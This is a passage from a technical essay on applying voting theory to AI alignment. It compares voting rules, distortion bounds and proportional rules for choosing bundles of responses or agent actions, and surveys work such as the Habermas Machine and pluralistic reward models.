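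In the example with three evaluators and six equally likely rankings, the evaluators could use the Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. The steps in value between choices are equal, so the option with the most points also has the highest total value. The Borda count therefore achieves the full 1.5, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the others' votes has no reason to lie. The loss of a third of the welfare came only from requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy.

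Ratings can raise expected welfare a little more. With at least five evaluators whose values follow the same distribution, Kim proves that some honest rating-based rule has higher expected welfare than every rule based on rankings. In a smaller example with two voters and three options, each voter ranks the options and reports whether her second choice is worth more or less than about 0.71, on a scale where her best is 1 and her worst is 0. Her second choice gets about 0.85 points if it is worth more and 0.35 if it is worth less, instead of the Borda count's 0.5. This raises expected welfare by 2.6%, from 1.583 to 1.625. Small changes in a voter's values around 0.71 make the options' chances of being chosen jump, so the rule doesn't meet the continuity conditions of Ehlers and colleagues.

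Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for a panel that knows only that it will see ten unlabelled responses from the same model. But once the evaluators read the responses, they may find one that is clearly good and expect others to like it too. For plans, symmetry is rarely reasonable, because everybody can guess that backups are more popular than deletions. Kim also assumes that an evaluator's values don't depend on what the others know. This suits matters of taste better than questions of fact, where an evaluator who learned that a colleague had found an error would probably change her mind.

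Without symmetry, an evaluator can again gain by lying under the Borda count. Suppose Ruth and Omar are the only evaluators. Ruth values doing both steps at 1, doing neither at 0 and doing only the backup at −2, and she knows from earlier votes that Omar's ranking is the reverse of hers. If she votes honestly, all three choices get 2 points, and a random tie-break gives her −1/3 on average. If she instead ranks doing neither first and doing both second, doing neither wins with 3 points and she gets 0.

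## Which voting rule should pick the bundle?

Ruth gained from her lie because she knew how Omar would vote. Even if everyone honestly ranks all the feasible bundles, the group still needs a rule for combining the rankings, and reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots.

Suppose five evaluators rank three feasible plans. Three rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. We can run six well-known rules on these ballots.

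Plurality counts first choices, so A wins by three votes to two.

Under the Borda count, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins.

Copeland's rule holds a majority vote between each pair of plans and picks the plan that wins the most votes. A beats both B and C by three to two, and B beats C by five to zero, so A wins. A is also a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote.

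Kemeny's rule chooses the collective ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all evaluators. The ranking A > B > C disagrees with each of the last two evaluators on two pairs of plans, for a total of four. B > A > C has five disagreements, B > C > A has six, and the other three rankings have at least nine each. A > B > C therefore wins, and the rule picks plan A.

Schulze's method compares plans using chains of majority wins. A chain's strength is its narrowest margin, and one plan defeats another if its strongest chain to the other plan is stronger than any chain back. Plan A beats plans B and C directly, and no chain leads back to A, so A wins.

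A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, gets all the probability, so the lottery picks A for certain.

Only the Borda count does not pick the Condorcet winner (nor would Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to the same ballots under ideal conditions). Borda's choice, B, has some merit because nobody ranks it last, while two out of five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, but also report the classic complaint that it can reward bland options over distinctive ones.

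### If C becomes infeasible

Suppose a new constraint makes C infeasible after the evaluators have ranked all three plans. If the organiser keeps the old Borda scores, B wins by 7 to 6. If she deletes C from the ballots and scores them again, A wins by 3 to 2. The reversal is odd because everyone ranked C below B, so C could not have won anyway.

Independence of infeasible options requires that people's opinions about options the group can't choose not affect the winner. An organiser can satisfy this condition under any voting rule by removing the infeasible bundles from the rankings before counting. For example, if the coding agent's evaluators rank all eight combinations of steps, she would remove the two that include a deletion without a backup.

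Arrow's independence condition requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how evaluators rank those two. This is much harder to meet, because it restricts the rule even when every option is feasible. Suppose all three plans remain feasible and the first three evaluators switch to ranking A over C over B. No evaluator has changed how they rank A against B, but A now has 6 points, C has 5 and B has 4, so B has dropped from ahead of A to behind it.

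Neither condition forbids the reversal we started with, since both leave open how the winner from three options relates to the winner from two. We could also require that removing a losing option never changes the winner, but no rule can meet this requirement if it always picks one winner and follows the majority between two options. Suppose a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, another prefers Z to X, and the rule picks X. If we remove Y, Z wins. Whichever option the rule picks at first, removing one of the losers changes the winner.

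Conitzer and colleagues take research since Arrow to show that, generally, a rule without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes must let other options affect how it orders two. One defense of this is that the other options may indicate how strongly evaluators prefer one plan to another. The two evaluators who put C between B and A place B two steps above A, while the other three put A and B next to each other, so the two may care more about the difference. But the number of steps between A and B also depends on which other plans someone chose to list.

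### Who writes the list

Someone who controls the list can exploit this. With only A and B on it, A leads 3 to 2 in Borda points. Each extra plan that all five evaluators rank just below B gives B five more points and A only three, so adding one plan makes B win 7 to 6.

The other five rules still pick A when C is added, but none of them can pick a good plan that nobody listed. Suppose the coding agent has no old tables to delete, so its only optional steps are the backup and the report. All five evaluators value the report at 1. Three value the backup at −2 and two value it at 2. If A includes neither step, B includes both and C includes only the backup, we get the rankings above. Everyone prefers the missing plan, which includes only the report, to A, and it would win under all six rules if it were listed.

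A team can easily list four plans, but when there are 120 possible sets of responses, or unlimited possible responses, someone has to choose which ones evaluators will see. That choice may matter more than the voting rule.

### Picking from a majority cycle

The rules disagree more when there is no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

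| Voters | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, with margins of 1, 3 and 7 votes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Y, with 9 first choices to 8 for X and 6 for Z |
| Borda | Z, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X |
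| Copeland | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | Y, because the ranking Y, Z, X has the fewest contradictions (30) |
| Schulze | Y, because its chain to X through Z has strength 3 and X beats it by only 1 |
| Maximal lottery | X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z with 1/11 |

X can win too, if the rule is instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first choices and counts again. It drops Z first, and X then beats Y.

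To find the maximal lottery, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the three probabilities. The lottery must not lose on average to any single option, so its expected margins against X, Y and Z must satisfy

$$7z - y \ge 0, \qquad x - 3z \ge 0, \qquad 3y - 7x \ge 0.$$

The only probabilities that satisfy all three are $x = 3/11$, $y = 7/11$ and $z = 1/11$, which make each expected margin zero. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Y gets the highest probability because Z's margin over X is the largest.

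When preferences among three options form a cycle with equal margins, a maximal lottery picks each option with probability one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment with cyclic preferences over three colours, in which a language model trained with a method based on maximal lotteries named each colour about 33% of the time.

A lottery seems reasonable for a model that answers the same question thousands of times. It's harder to defend for a plan that an agent will carry out once, since the evaluators who wanted Y may end up with Z because of a random draw. The probabilities can also jump when a single voter changes their ranking. If one of the four voters who rank X, Y, Z swapped X and Y, Y would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would go from 64% to 100%.

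### What rankings can hide

We can also judge rules by how much welfare they might lose because rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Distortion, the worst-case ratio we used earlier to compare ballots, measures this loss.

If each of the five evaluators values her best plan at 1 and her worst at 0, A is worth exactly 3 in total. B is worth 2 to the two evaluators who rank it first, plus an unknown amount to the others. If the other three like B almost as much as A, B is worth nearly 5, so picking A can have a distortion of 5/3. If B is worth almost nothing to them, picking B gives 2 where 3 was possible, a distortion of 3/2. By this measure B is the safer choice, even though A is the Condorcet winner. A lottery that picks A with probability 5/11 and B otherwise is safer than either, with a distortion of 11/9, or about 1.22.

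Comparing voting rules by distortion has led to some strange recommendations. The classical model assumes that people rank options exactly by value and that each person's values sum to 1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reports that under these assumptions, plurality does as well as any deterministic rule can, with distortion of order $m^2$ for $m$ options, while Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion.

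Suppose three evaluators have different favourites but all rank a fourth option second. If each favourite is ranked third by one of the other evaluators and last by the other, the fourth option wins under Borda with 6 points to each favourite's 4. It also beats each favourite head-to-head by two votes to one. But if each evaluator cares only about her favourite, the winner is worth nothing to anyone. This worst case depends on everyone's second choice being worthless, and most people would call the fourth option a good compromise.

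### Noisy votes

Recent work gets more sensible results by assuming that votes are noisy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1, and they apply the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. They replace the difference in reward scores with $\eta$ times the difference between the person's values for the two options, where $\eta$ measures how consistently people's votes follow their values. People who hardly care which of two options wins vote almost at random, so the size of a majority in a large group carries some information about how strongly people feel.

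Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}},$$

however many options there are. The proof is short. The curve in the Bradley–Terry formula is steepest where the two values are equal, with slope $\eta/4$, and flattens out as they move apart. This lets us bound the share of votes that one option wins against another by a straight-line function of their average values. A maximal lottery wins at least half the votes on average against any option, including the best one. Putting this into the bound shows that the best option is worth at most $D(\eta)$ times as much as the lottery.

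No rule can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. Take $\eta = 5$, and suppose about 2.5% of people value one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Votes then split evenly between any two options, so no rule can identify the option the small group favors, although its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

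Alipour and Goyal assume that people produce whole rankings in a similar way. An evaluator picks her first choice with probability proportional to $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the option's value to her, then picks her second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. They prove that Borda and Copeland have a distortion of at most $2D(\eta)$. Gölz and colleagues had already shown that Borda's distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$, which is tighter when $\eta$ is below about 3.8. The table uses whichever bound is lower.

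| $\eta$ | Chance of preferring an option worth 1 to one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda, at most | Copeland, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

For large $\eta$, Borda and Copeland can lose about as much as their bounds allow, so maximal lotteries are about twice as good in the worst case.

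Rules that rely mainly on first choices do badly. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options, and that plurality's does too, up to a limit exponential in $\eta$. This reverses the classical advice, and it matters for bundles because there are usually many of them.

The results depend on the noise having the right form. Someone who always prefers a formal tone but cares very little about it would vote like a person with strong feelings, so the rule would overestimate how much tone matters to her. The model also uses the same $\eta$ for everyone, though some evaluators are surely more careful than others, and it describes very large groups better than a panel of five.

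### Values built from features

Another approach keeps rankings exact but limits what people can value. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes each option by its amounts of $d$ features and each voter by a weight for each feature. A voter's value for an option is the sum of the option's feature amounts, each multiplied by the voter's weight for that feature. The amounts and weights can't be negative, and each option's amounts and each voter's weights sum to 1.

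The best distortion then depends on the number of features, $d$, instead of the number of options. A randomized rule that is given the features can achieve a distortion of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible, and one that isn't given them can achieve order $d$. No deterministic rule does better than order $d^2$. The best deterministic rule in the paper achieves order $d^3$ by finding the option with the most of each feature and holding a plurality vote among those options. Ordinary plurality can do much worse, because its distortion still grows with the number of options when there are enough voters.

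This fits some bundle choices well. If a system must show three of ten responses, we can treat each response as a feature and give every set an amount of 1/3 for each response it contains. There are 120 sets but only ten features. Ignoring constant factors, $\sqrt{10}$ is about 3, while $\sqrt{120}$ is about 11.

The assumptions exclude many evaluators, though. They require that no voter dislike any response, so the model can't represent Ruth's objection to backups. Ge and colleagues also require every voter's weights to be a mixture of the available options, which in this example excludes anyone who puts more than a third of her total weight on a single response.

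### Preferences as distances

In the metric model, evaluators and options are points in a space, and an option's distance from an evaluator measures how bad it is for her. The rule uses only the rankings, and distortion compares the evaluators' average distance from its choice with the lowest average distance for any available option.

Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains the basic limits with two evaluators who disagree about two options one unit apart. One evaluator may be at her favourite while the other is halfway between the two options and only just prefers the other one. The average distance from the evaluators is then 1/4 for the first evaluator's favourite and 3/4 for the other option. The rankings don't show which evaluator is in the middle, so any fixed choice may be the worse option, with three times the average distance of the better one.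 A coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1/2, which is twice the minimum.

The best deterministic rules achieve a distortion of 3 in general. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) lists 5 for Copeland and $2m - 1$ for plurality with $m$ options. The best known guarantee for randomized rules was 2.753 until August 2026, when Frank (*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, 2026) and Ye (*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, 2026) independently reached 2.5 with the same rule. The rule uses a coin toss to choose between a maximal lottery and a new procedure that Ye calls the veto lottery.

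In the veto lottery, each option starts with a score equal to its share of first choices. The evaluators then all lower scores at the same time, each steadily reducing the score of the surviving option they rank last. An option drops out when its score reaches zero. Each option's probability of being chosen is proportional to its average score over the whole process.

With the five evaluators from before, A's score starts at 0.6, B's at 0.4 and C's at zero. Three evaluators lower B's score and two lower A's. B's score reaches zero two-thirds of the way through, when A's is still 1/3, and all five evaluators then lower A's. The average scores give A a probability of 11/15 and B a probability of 4/15. The maximal lottery always picks A, so the combined rule picks A with probability 13/15.

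The two halves make up for each other's weaknesses. Roughly, let $r$ be the share of evaluators whose rankings go against the general agreement about which options are better. The proof bounds the extra cost of a maximal lottery by $r$ or 1/2, whichever is smaller, and that of the veto lottery by $r^2$. When most evaluators agree, $r$ is small and $r^2$ is much smaller, so the veto lottery does especially well. The average of the two bounds is at most $\frac{3}{4}r$, which leads to a distortion of $1 + 2 \times \frac{3}{4} = 2.5$.

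This record lasted only a few weeks. Shah reached 2.1441, and in September Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, reached 2.1248. No rule can get below 2.1126, so little improvement is still possible. Both papers generalise maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery draws an option at random so that no rival beats the draw more than half the time when a random evaluator compares the two. In the new rules, the rival has to beat several draws at once. The version with two draws has a distortion of 7/3 and requires only how often each option is people's favourite among three, which is much easier to ask for than a full ranking. Shah obtained the proofs with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and then verified them. Cai and colleagues say that the main ideas of their analysis came from that model and GPT-6 Astra.

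A maximal lottery doesn't need a full ranking either, but relying on pairwise votes limits how low distortion can go. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) gives 3 as the lowest possible distortion for randomized rules that use only the share of votes on each pair. The lowest possible is 4 if they use only the winner of each pair.

Bundles fit the metric model if evaluators disagree about which items are good but agree on how much each item matters. An evaluator's distance from a bundle is then the total importance of the items on which it differs from her favourite bundle, which may be infeasible. Ruth values the deletion at 3 and the backup at −2, so she is 2 away from doing both steps, 3 away from doing neither, and 5 away from doing only the backup. But if her colleagues care more about backups than deletions, the group may not fit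 into a single space. Gölz and colleagues make a related objection. The metric model implies that if one person likes two options, anyone else who likes the first must also like the second, which is often false.

### Counting when there are many bundles

The next table compares the six rules and shows how much counting they need when a system must show three of ten responses.

| Rule | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Exact copies of an option can affect the others' chances | Counting for 120 sets |
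|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | One set per ballot |
| Borda | No | Yes | 120 scores per ballot |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | 7,140 pairwise votes |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | 7,140 pairwise votes, then a search among 120! rankings |
| Schulze | Yes | No | 7,140 pairwise votes, then about 1.7 million simple steps |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | No | 7,140 pairwise votes, then a linear program with 120 unknowns |

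A computer can do all of this quickly for 120 sets, except perhaps for Kemeny's rule. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, although good software can often do it for real ballots. With 20 optional items and no constraints, there are about a million bundles and 550 billion pairs of bundles, so every rule that relies on pairwise votes becomes impractical unless preferences have some structure.

If preferences are separable and every bundle is feasible, only one bundle can be a Condorcet winner, the one that contains exactly the items that most people like. Any other bundle includes an item that most people dislike or omits one that they like, so it loses to the same bundle with that item changed. But the bundle of majority-liked items may lose as well. In the earlier example of three steps that each had one fierce opponent, this bundle contains all three steps, but everyone prefers doing nothing,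 so there is no Condorcet winner.

In practice, a developer with a million bundles will draw up a shortlist and ask people to rank it. The result then depends on how good the shortlist is.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses a language model to write the shortlist. The members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question, and the model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and Schulze's method combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and rank new versions.

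The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together during the process. The findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample.

Schulze's method suits this job because a language model may well write the same statement twice, and exact copies don't change which statement wins. Other parts of the system are probably weaker than the voting rule. The ballots are predictions, and if the second model is worse at predicting unusual opinions, the ballots of people who hold them will be less accurate. The first model also writes all the candidate statements, so a statement it never drafts can't win, even if it would have been popular. Group members can correct this through criticism only if they notice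 what is missing.

A vote also can't establish that a statement is true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't check facts, keep discussion on topic or moderate it. A group that shares a false belief could therefore end up with a clear and popular statement of it.

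## How can one bundle serve several groups?

The Habermas Machine chooses one statement for a whole group, so people who disagree must either accept a compromise or lose. A bundle can include more than one view. Suppose five evaluators are choosing three responses for a system to show side by side. Three of them approve only a-responses, which contain code, and the other two approve only b-responses, which explain the answer in plain words. A single response would leave at least two of them with nothing they approve of. If the system shows two a-responses and one b-response, everyone gets something they approve of.

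Plain approval voting doesn't produce this compromise, because it fills the bundle with the items that the most people approve, which here are three a-responses. In an example from *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021), five voters approve a, b and c, while four others approve only d. Approval voting fills three places with a, b and c, so the other four voters get nothing they approve.

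### Three rules that mix

Proportional approval voting gives each evaluator's second approved item less weight than her first, and her third less again. If a bundle contains $r$ items that she approves, she contributes

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r}$$

points, and the feasible bundle with the most points wins.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule scores a bundle using only each evaluator's favourite item in it. With approval ballots, it picks the bundle that gives the most evaluators at least one item they approve. The table compares the possible bundles in our example.

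| Bundle | Total approvals | Proportional approval score | People with an approved item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three a | 9 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Two a, one b | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| One a, two b | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Three b | 6 | 3.7 | 2 |

Proportional approval voting picks two a-responses and one b-response. Chamberlin–Courant scores the two mixed bundles equally because it counts at most one approved item per evaluator.

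The method of equal shares gives each evaluator an equal amount of imaginary money. Here each item costs 1 and there are three places, so each of the five people gets 0.6. Supporters of an item split its cost equally, and anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever she has left. The rule repeatedly buys the item for which the largest individual payment is lowest. It first buys an a-response, for which three people pay 1/3 each, and then a b-response, for which two people pay 1/2 each. The a-supporters now have 0.8 between them, which is too little for another item, so the third place stays empty.

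The organiser can fill it by raising everyone's starting amount. With 2/3 each, the three a-supporters can afford a second a-response, which gives the same result as proportional approval voting.

Researchers test such rules with a condition called extended justified representation. With $k$ places in the bundle and $n$ evaluators, a group of at least $\ell n/k$ people who all approve the same $\ell$ items has a claim to $\ell$ places, so at least one member must approve at least $\ell$ items in the winning bundle. In our example $n/k$ is 5/3, so each group can claim one place. Both mixed bundles meet the condition, but a bundle of three a-responses doesn't. Proportional approval voting always meets it when the only constraint is the number of items.

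### Rankings of items don't rank bundles

Approval ballots treat all approved items as equally good. A ranking gives more information, but it may not show which bundle an evaluator prefers. For example, Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, consider a voter who ranks six items from a to f and must compare {a, f} with {b, d}.

Bundle {a, f} wins if we compare the voter's best item in each bundle, since a is her favourite. But if we add up Borda scores, with items a to f worth 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, {b, d} gets 6 and {a, f} gets 5. Only the voter can say which bundle she would rather have.

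This problem is common even with additive preferences. An item ranking determines which of two equal-sized bundles is better only if one bundle's best item is at least as good as the other's best, its second-best is at least as good as the other's second-best, and so on. For pairs from six items, the ranking determines 90 of the 105 comparisons. For sets of three from ten responses, it determines 4,830 of 7,140, leaving about a third undetermined.

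The choice between the two measures depends on how people will use the bundle. If a user reads three responses and keeps one, the item she likes best matters most, so Chamberlin–Courant is a sensible rule. If every item takes effect, as with the principles in a constitution, the sum matters more, and choosing the items with the highest Borda totals makes more sense.

### What a group can claim under constraints

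When bundles must satisfy complicated constraints, a group's proportional share isn't obvious. Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, base a group's share on what the other evaluators could lose. If a group of $s$ people out of $n$ claims $\ell$ items, everyone else could claim about $\ell(n-s)/s$ in proportion. So the group deserves $\ell$ items if, for every feasible bundle with fewer than $\ell(n-s)/s$ items, it can add $\ell$ items that all its members approve and still satisfy the constraints.

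Masařík and colleagues prove that, under any constraints, some feasible bundle meets every such claim, meaning that at least one member of each deserving group approves at least $\ell$ items in the bundle. Familiar rules can fail to find such a bundle. Proportional approval voting is certain to succeed only if the constraints form a matroid. In a matroid, whenever one feasible bundle is smaller than another, we can add some new item from the larger bundle to the smaller one and keep it feasible. A limit of three items out of ten has this property.

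The coding agent has a budget of 50 minutes. It can spend 40 minutes searching for security holes, or 30 on the slow tests and 20 on the documentation. The search leaves too little time for either of the other two tasks.

Suppose four of seven evaluators approve only the search, while the other three approve the tests and the documentation. Under proportional approval voting, the search scores 4 and the other two tasks together score 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the tests and documentation win. The four evaluators then get nothing, even though they deserve one item by the definition above, since the other three could claim only 3/4 of an item.

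Whether the rule has wronged the majority depends on how a fair share is defined, and another definition gives the opposite answer. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) also states a version for budgets, in which a group can claim whatever it could buy with its share of the money. If the 50 minutes are treated as the budget, the majority's four-sevenths is about 29 minutes, which is too little for the search, and the minority's three-sevenths is about 21, which is enough for the documentation, so only the minority has a claim. Counting items makes sense when they all take up about the same amount of room, and Masařík and colleagues adapt their definitions for cases where the sizes differ.

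Counting items can also favour a divisive bundle. Suppose all seven evaluators approve the search and five of them also approve the tests and the documentation. Counting items entitles those five to two items, so the agent must skip the search, and the other two evaluators get nothing they approve. The budget version avoids this because five-sevenths of the 50 minutes covers the tests or the documentation but not both.

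These models also assume that no item makes a bundle worse for anyone, but the backup makes a bundle worse for Ruth. Masařík and colleagues represent opposition to an item by adding an artificial item for leaving it out. Ruth could then approve "no backup", and a new constraint would stop it from appearing alongside the backup. But once the team adds its rule about deletions, the constraints no longer form a matroid, because "no backup" is a feasible bundle by itself and we can't add either item to it from the larger feasible bundle of a backup and a deletion.

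Skowron extends the method of equal shares to evaluators who give each item a number instead of a tick. Evaluators save up virtual money, and the rule delays their purchases until just before a purchase would break a constraint. The rule then buys the items they can afford, removes any items that no longer fit, and continues. Proportional approval voting can lose its guarantees if ticks are simply replaced with numbers.

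### Decisions that force other decisions

Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, count how many yes-or-no decisions each evaluator agrees with, including decisions to leave things out. Sometimes no outcome is proportional. For example, a constitution might have to contain exactly one of two principles, and two people might disagree about which. Each person is half of the group and could claim one of the two decisions, but any feasible outcome matches both of one person's choices and neither of the other's.

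The situation improves when the constraints are simple dependencies and exclusions, and changing one decision forces at most a few others to change. Let $k$ be the largest number of decisions that must change together. For the coding agent, $k$ is 2 because adding a deletion may require adding a backup.

Suppose a constitution involves 30 yes-or-no decisions with $k = 2$, and 40% of evaluators agree with one another on all 30. In proportion, they could claim 12 decisions. If they can point to a suitable feasible alternative, Chingoma and colleagues guarantee that at least one of them agrees with a minimum number of decisions:

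| Rule | General guarantee, for a proportional claim of $c$ decisions | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Equal shares, with higher prices for decisions that force others | $c/k - 1$ | 5 |
| Proportional approval voting, improved one feasible change at a time | $2c/(k+1) - (k-1)$ | 7 |
| An auction in which groups pay to change decisions | $c - (k-1)$ | 11 |

The second and third guarantees require every evaluator's ballot to be feasible. All three guarantees are modest, since without constraints, tossing a coin for each decision would match 15 of the group's choices on average. They do prevent the group from losing every decision, as it would under majority voting if the other 60% disagreed with it on everything.

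### Free riding on popular items

Proportional rules give evaluators a reason to hide some of what they like. In an example from Peters, three voters approve a, b and c, two approve a, b and d, and the bundle holds three items. Proportional approval voting picks a, b and c, with 8.5 points to about 8.2 for a, b and d. If one of the last two voters approves only d, the rule counts d as the first item she likes. Then a, b and d wins by about 7.3 to 7, and she gets all three items she likes.

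Peters proves that no rule avoids this problem if it is proportional in even a very weak sense. The theorem applies when there are at least three places, more items than places, and a number of evaluators divisible by the number of places. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- It never picks an item that nobody approves if enough approved items are available.
- When any two ballots are either identical or have no item in common, it includes an item if at least $n/k$ people approve only that item.
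- Nobody can keep all the approved items she would have got and gain another by leaving approved items off her ballot.

A computer search established the smallest case, with three voters and four items, and Peters turned it into a proof that people can check by hand. The proof starts with one voter who approves a and b, another who approves c and a third who approves d. Both c and d must win, so the rule has to choose between a and b. The proof then changes one ballot at a time, and each change determines the next winner, until the last winner contradicts the first. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) finds a similar conflict when people approve whole parties and a party can win several seats.

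Plain approval voting is not proportional, and it is strategy-proof only in the sense that nobody can get more approved items by misreporting. This is consistent with the earlier result that a strategy-proof rule for choosing exactly three of ten responses requires a dictator, because that result covered all additive preferences. Under approval voting, someone who badly wants one response and mildly likes another can still gain by approving only the first.

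Rankings don't remove the incentive either. Lieberman and Jones describe an election with five candidates for two places, which go to the candidates with the highest Borda totals. One voter honestly ranks a, b and c and leaves the rest blank. The totals are 11 for a, 13 for b and 12 for c, so her third choice beats her first. If she leaves c off, its total falls to 10, and a and b win.

### Slates of statements

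All these rules need a list of items, but nobody can list every opinion that a group might want to express. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to build a set of statements that represents many people's written opinions. The model writes a statement that a given number of people would strongly support, and it predicts how well any statement represents a particular person.

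To represent 100 people with five statements, the process looks for a statement that 20 of them would like as much as possible. It assigns those 20 to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with the other 80. If the model did this perfectly, no group of 20 could point to a missing statement that all of them rated higher than any of them rated their assigned statement.

In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the resulting five statements. This result doesn't show how much the selection method contributed, since having five statements instead of one could also have an effect.

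Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They limit the total length of the statements, so a long statement needs more supporters than a short one. They also prove guarantees that allow for some error by the model. They tested the method with GPT-4o on opinions about improving a city and on reviews of medicines.

### Several reward models instead of one

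A bundle can also consist of reward models. If labellers split 60–40 between two responses, a single model just gives the majority's response a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several models. They call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of models that score the first response higher equals the share of labellers who prefer it. With five models and a 60–40 split, three would score the majority's response higher and two would score the other higher. Developers can then train a separate policy on each model, and they don't need to know which labeller belongs to which group.

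A fairly small set can come close to this. Suppose we drew $m$ labellers at random and had a model that exactly matched each one's preferences. If a share $p$ of all labellers prefer the first of two responses, the share of models that rank it higher would differ from $p$ by an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/m$, which is at most $1/(4m)$. With 25 models, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. The hard part is training such models when each labeller has judged only a few pairs.

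Even perfect calibration doesn't reveal which groups exist. Suppose half of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The labellers split 50–50 on every pair. The splits would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but the groups' favourites would then be B and C instead of A and C.

### Shares of a model's answers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to make a model's answers proportional despite this ambiguity. They aim for a policy that gives each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. The answers are proportional over many conversations, since each user still sees one response at a time.

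For each response, the method finds the lowest share of people who prefer it in any pairwise comparison. If that share is 30% for response A, at most 30% of people can have A as their favourite. The method chooses each response with probability proportional to this upper limit. If people split 51–49 between two responses, it chooses the first 51% of the time and the second 49%, whereas reward maximisation would always choose the first.

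In the example with A, B and C, each limit is 50%, so each response gets a probability of one third. Two of the responses are each the favourite of half the labellers, so they get only two-thirds of their proportional share. With $M$ responses, the highest guarantee possible for any method that uses only pairwise comparisons is $2/M$ of each group's proportional share.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The language model tests used simulated preferences over ten colours and preferences that GPT-4.1 supplied for responses differing in expertise or style. The table compares the most proportional setting with standard training, which was RLHF for the films and direct preference optimisation (training on comparisons without a separate reward model) for the language model. "Win rate" is how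 often people prefer the policy's choice to a random film or to the original model's response. "Lowest share of due" is the smallest ratio of a response's probability to the share of people who rank it first.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, standard | Lowest share of due, proportional | Lowest share of due, standard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Films | 60% | 78% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
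| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Proportionality required a large sacrifice in the first two tests and a small one in the others. The last two tests are weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 also sorted the trained model's responses into groups, which added noise. A setting in the method lets developers move gradually from proportional answers towards majority winners.

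The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. No matter how it misreports, a group with 20% of the evaluators can't raise its favourite's probability above 60%, which is still three times its share.

### When the majority's bundle is better

Three of the five evaluators who chose three responses would rather have three a-responses than any mixture, so the all-a bundle is the Condorcet winner. It also has the most approvals. If every approved item is worth the same to everyone who approves it, the mixed bundle lowers total welfare from 9 to 8. Kim and colleagues prove that policies face a similar conflict. No policy can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group's favourite some part of its share.

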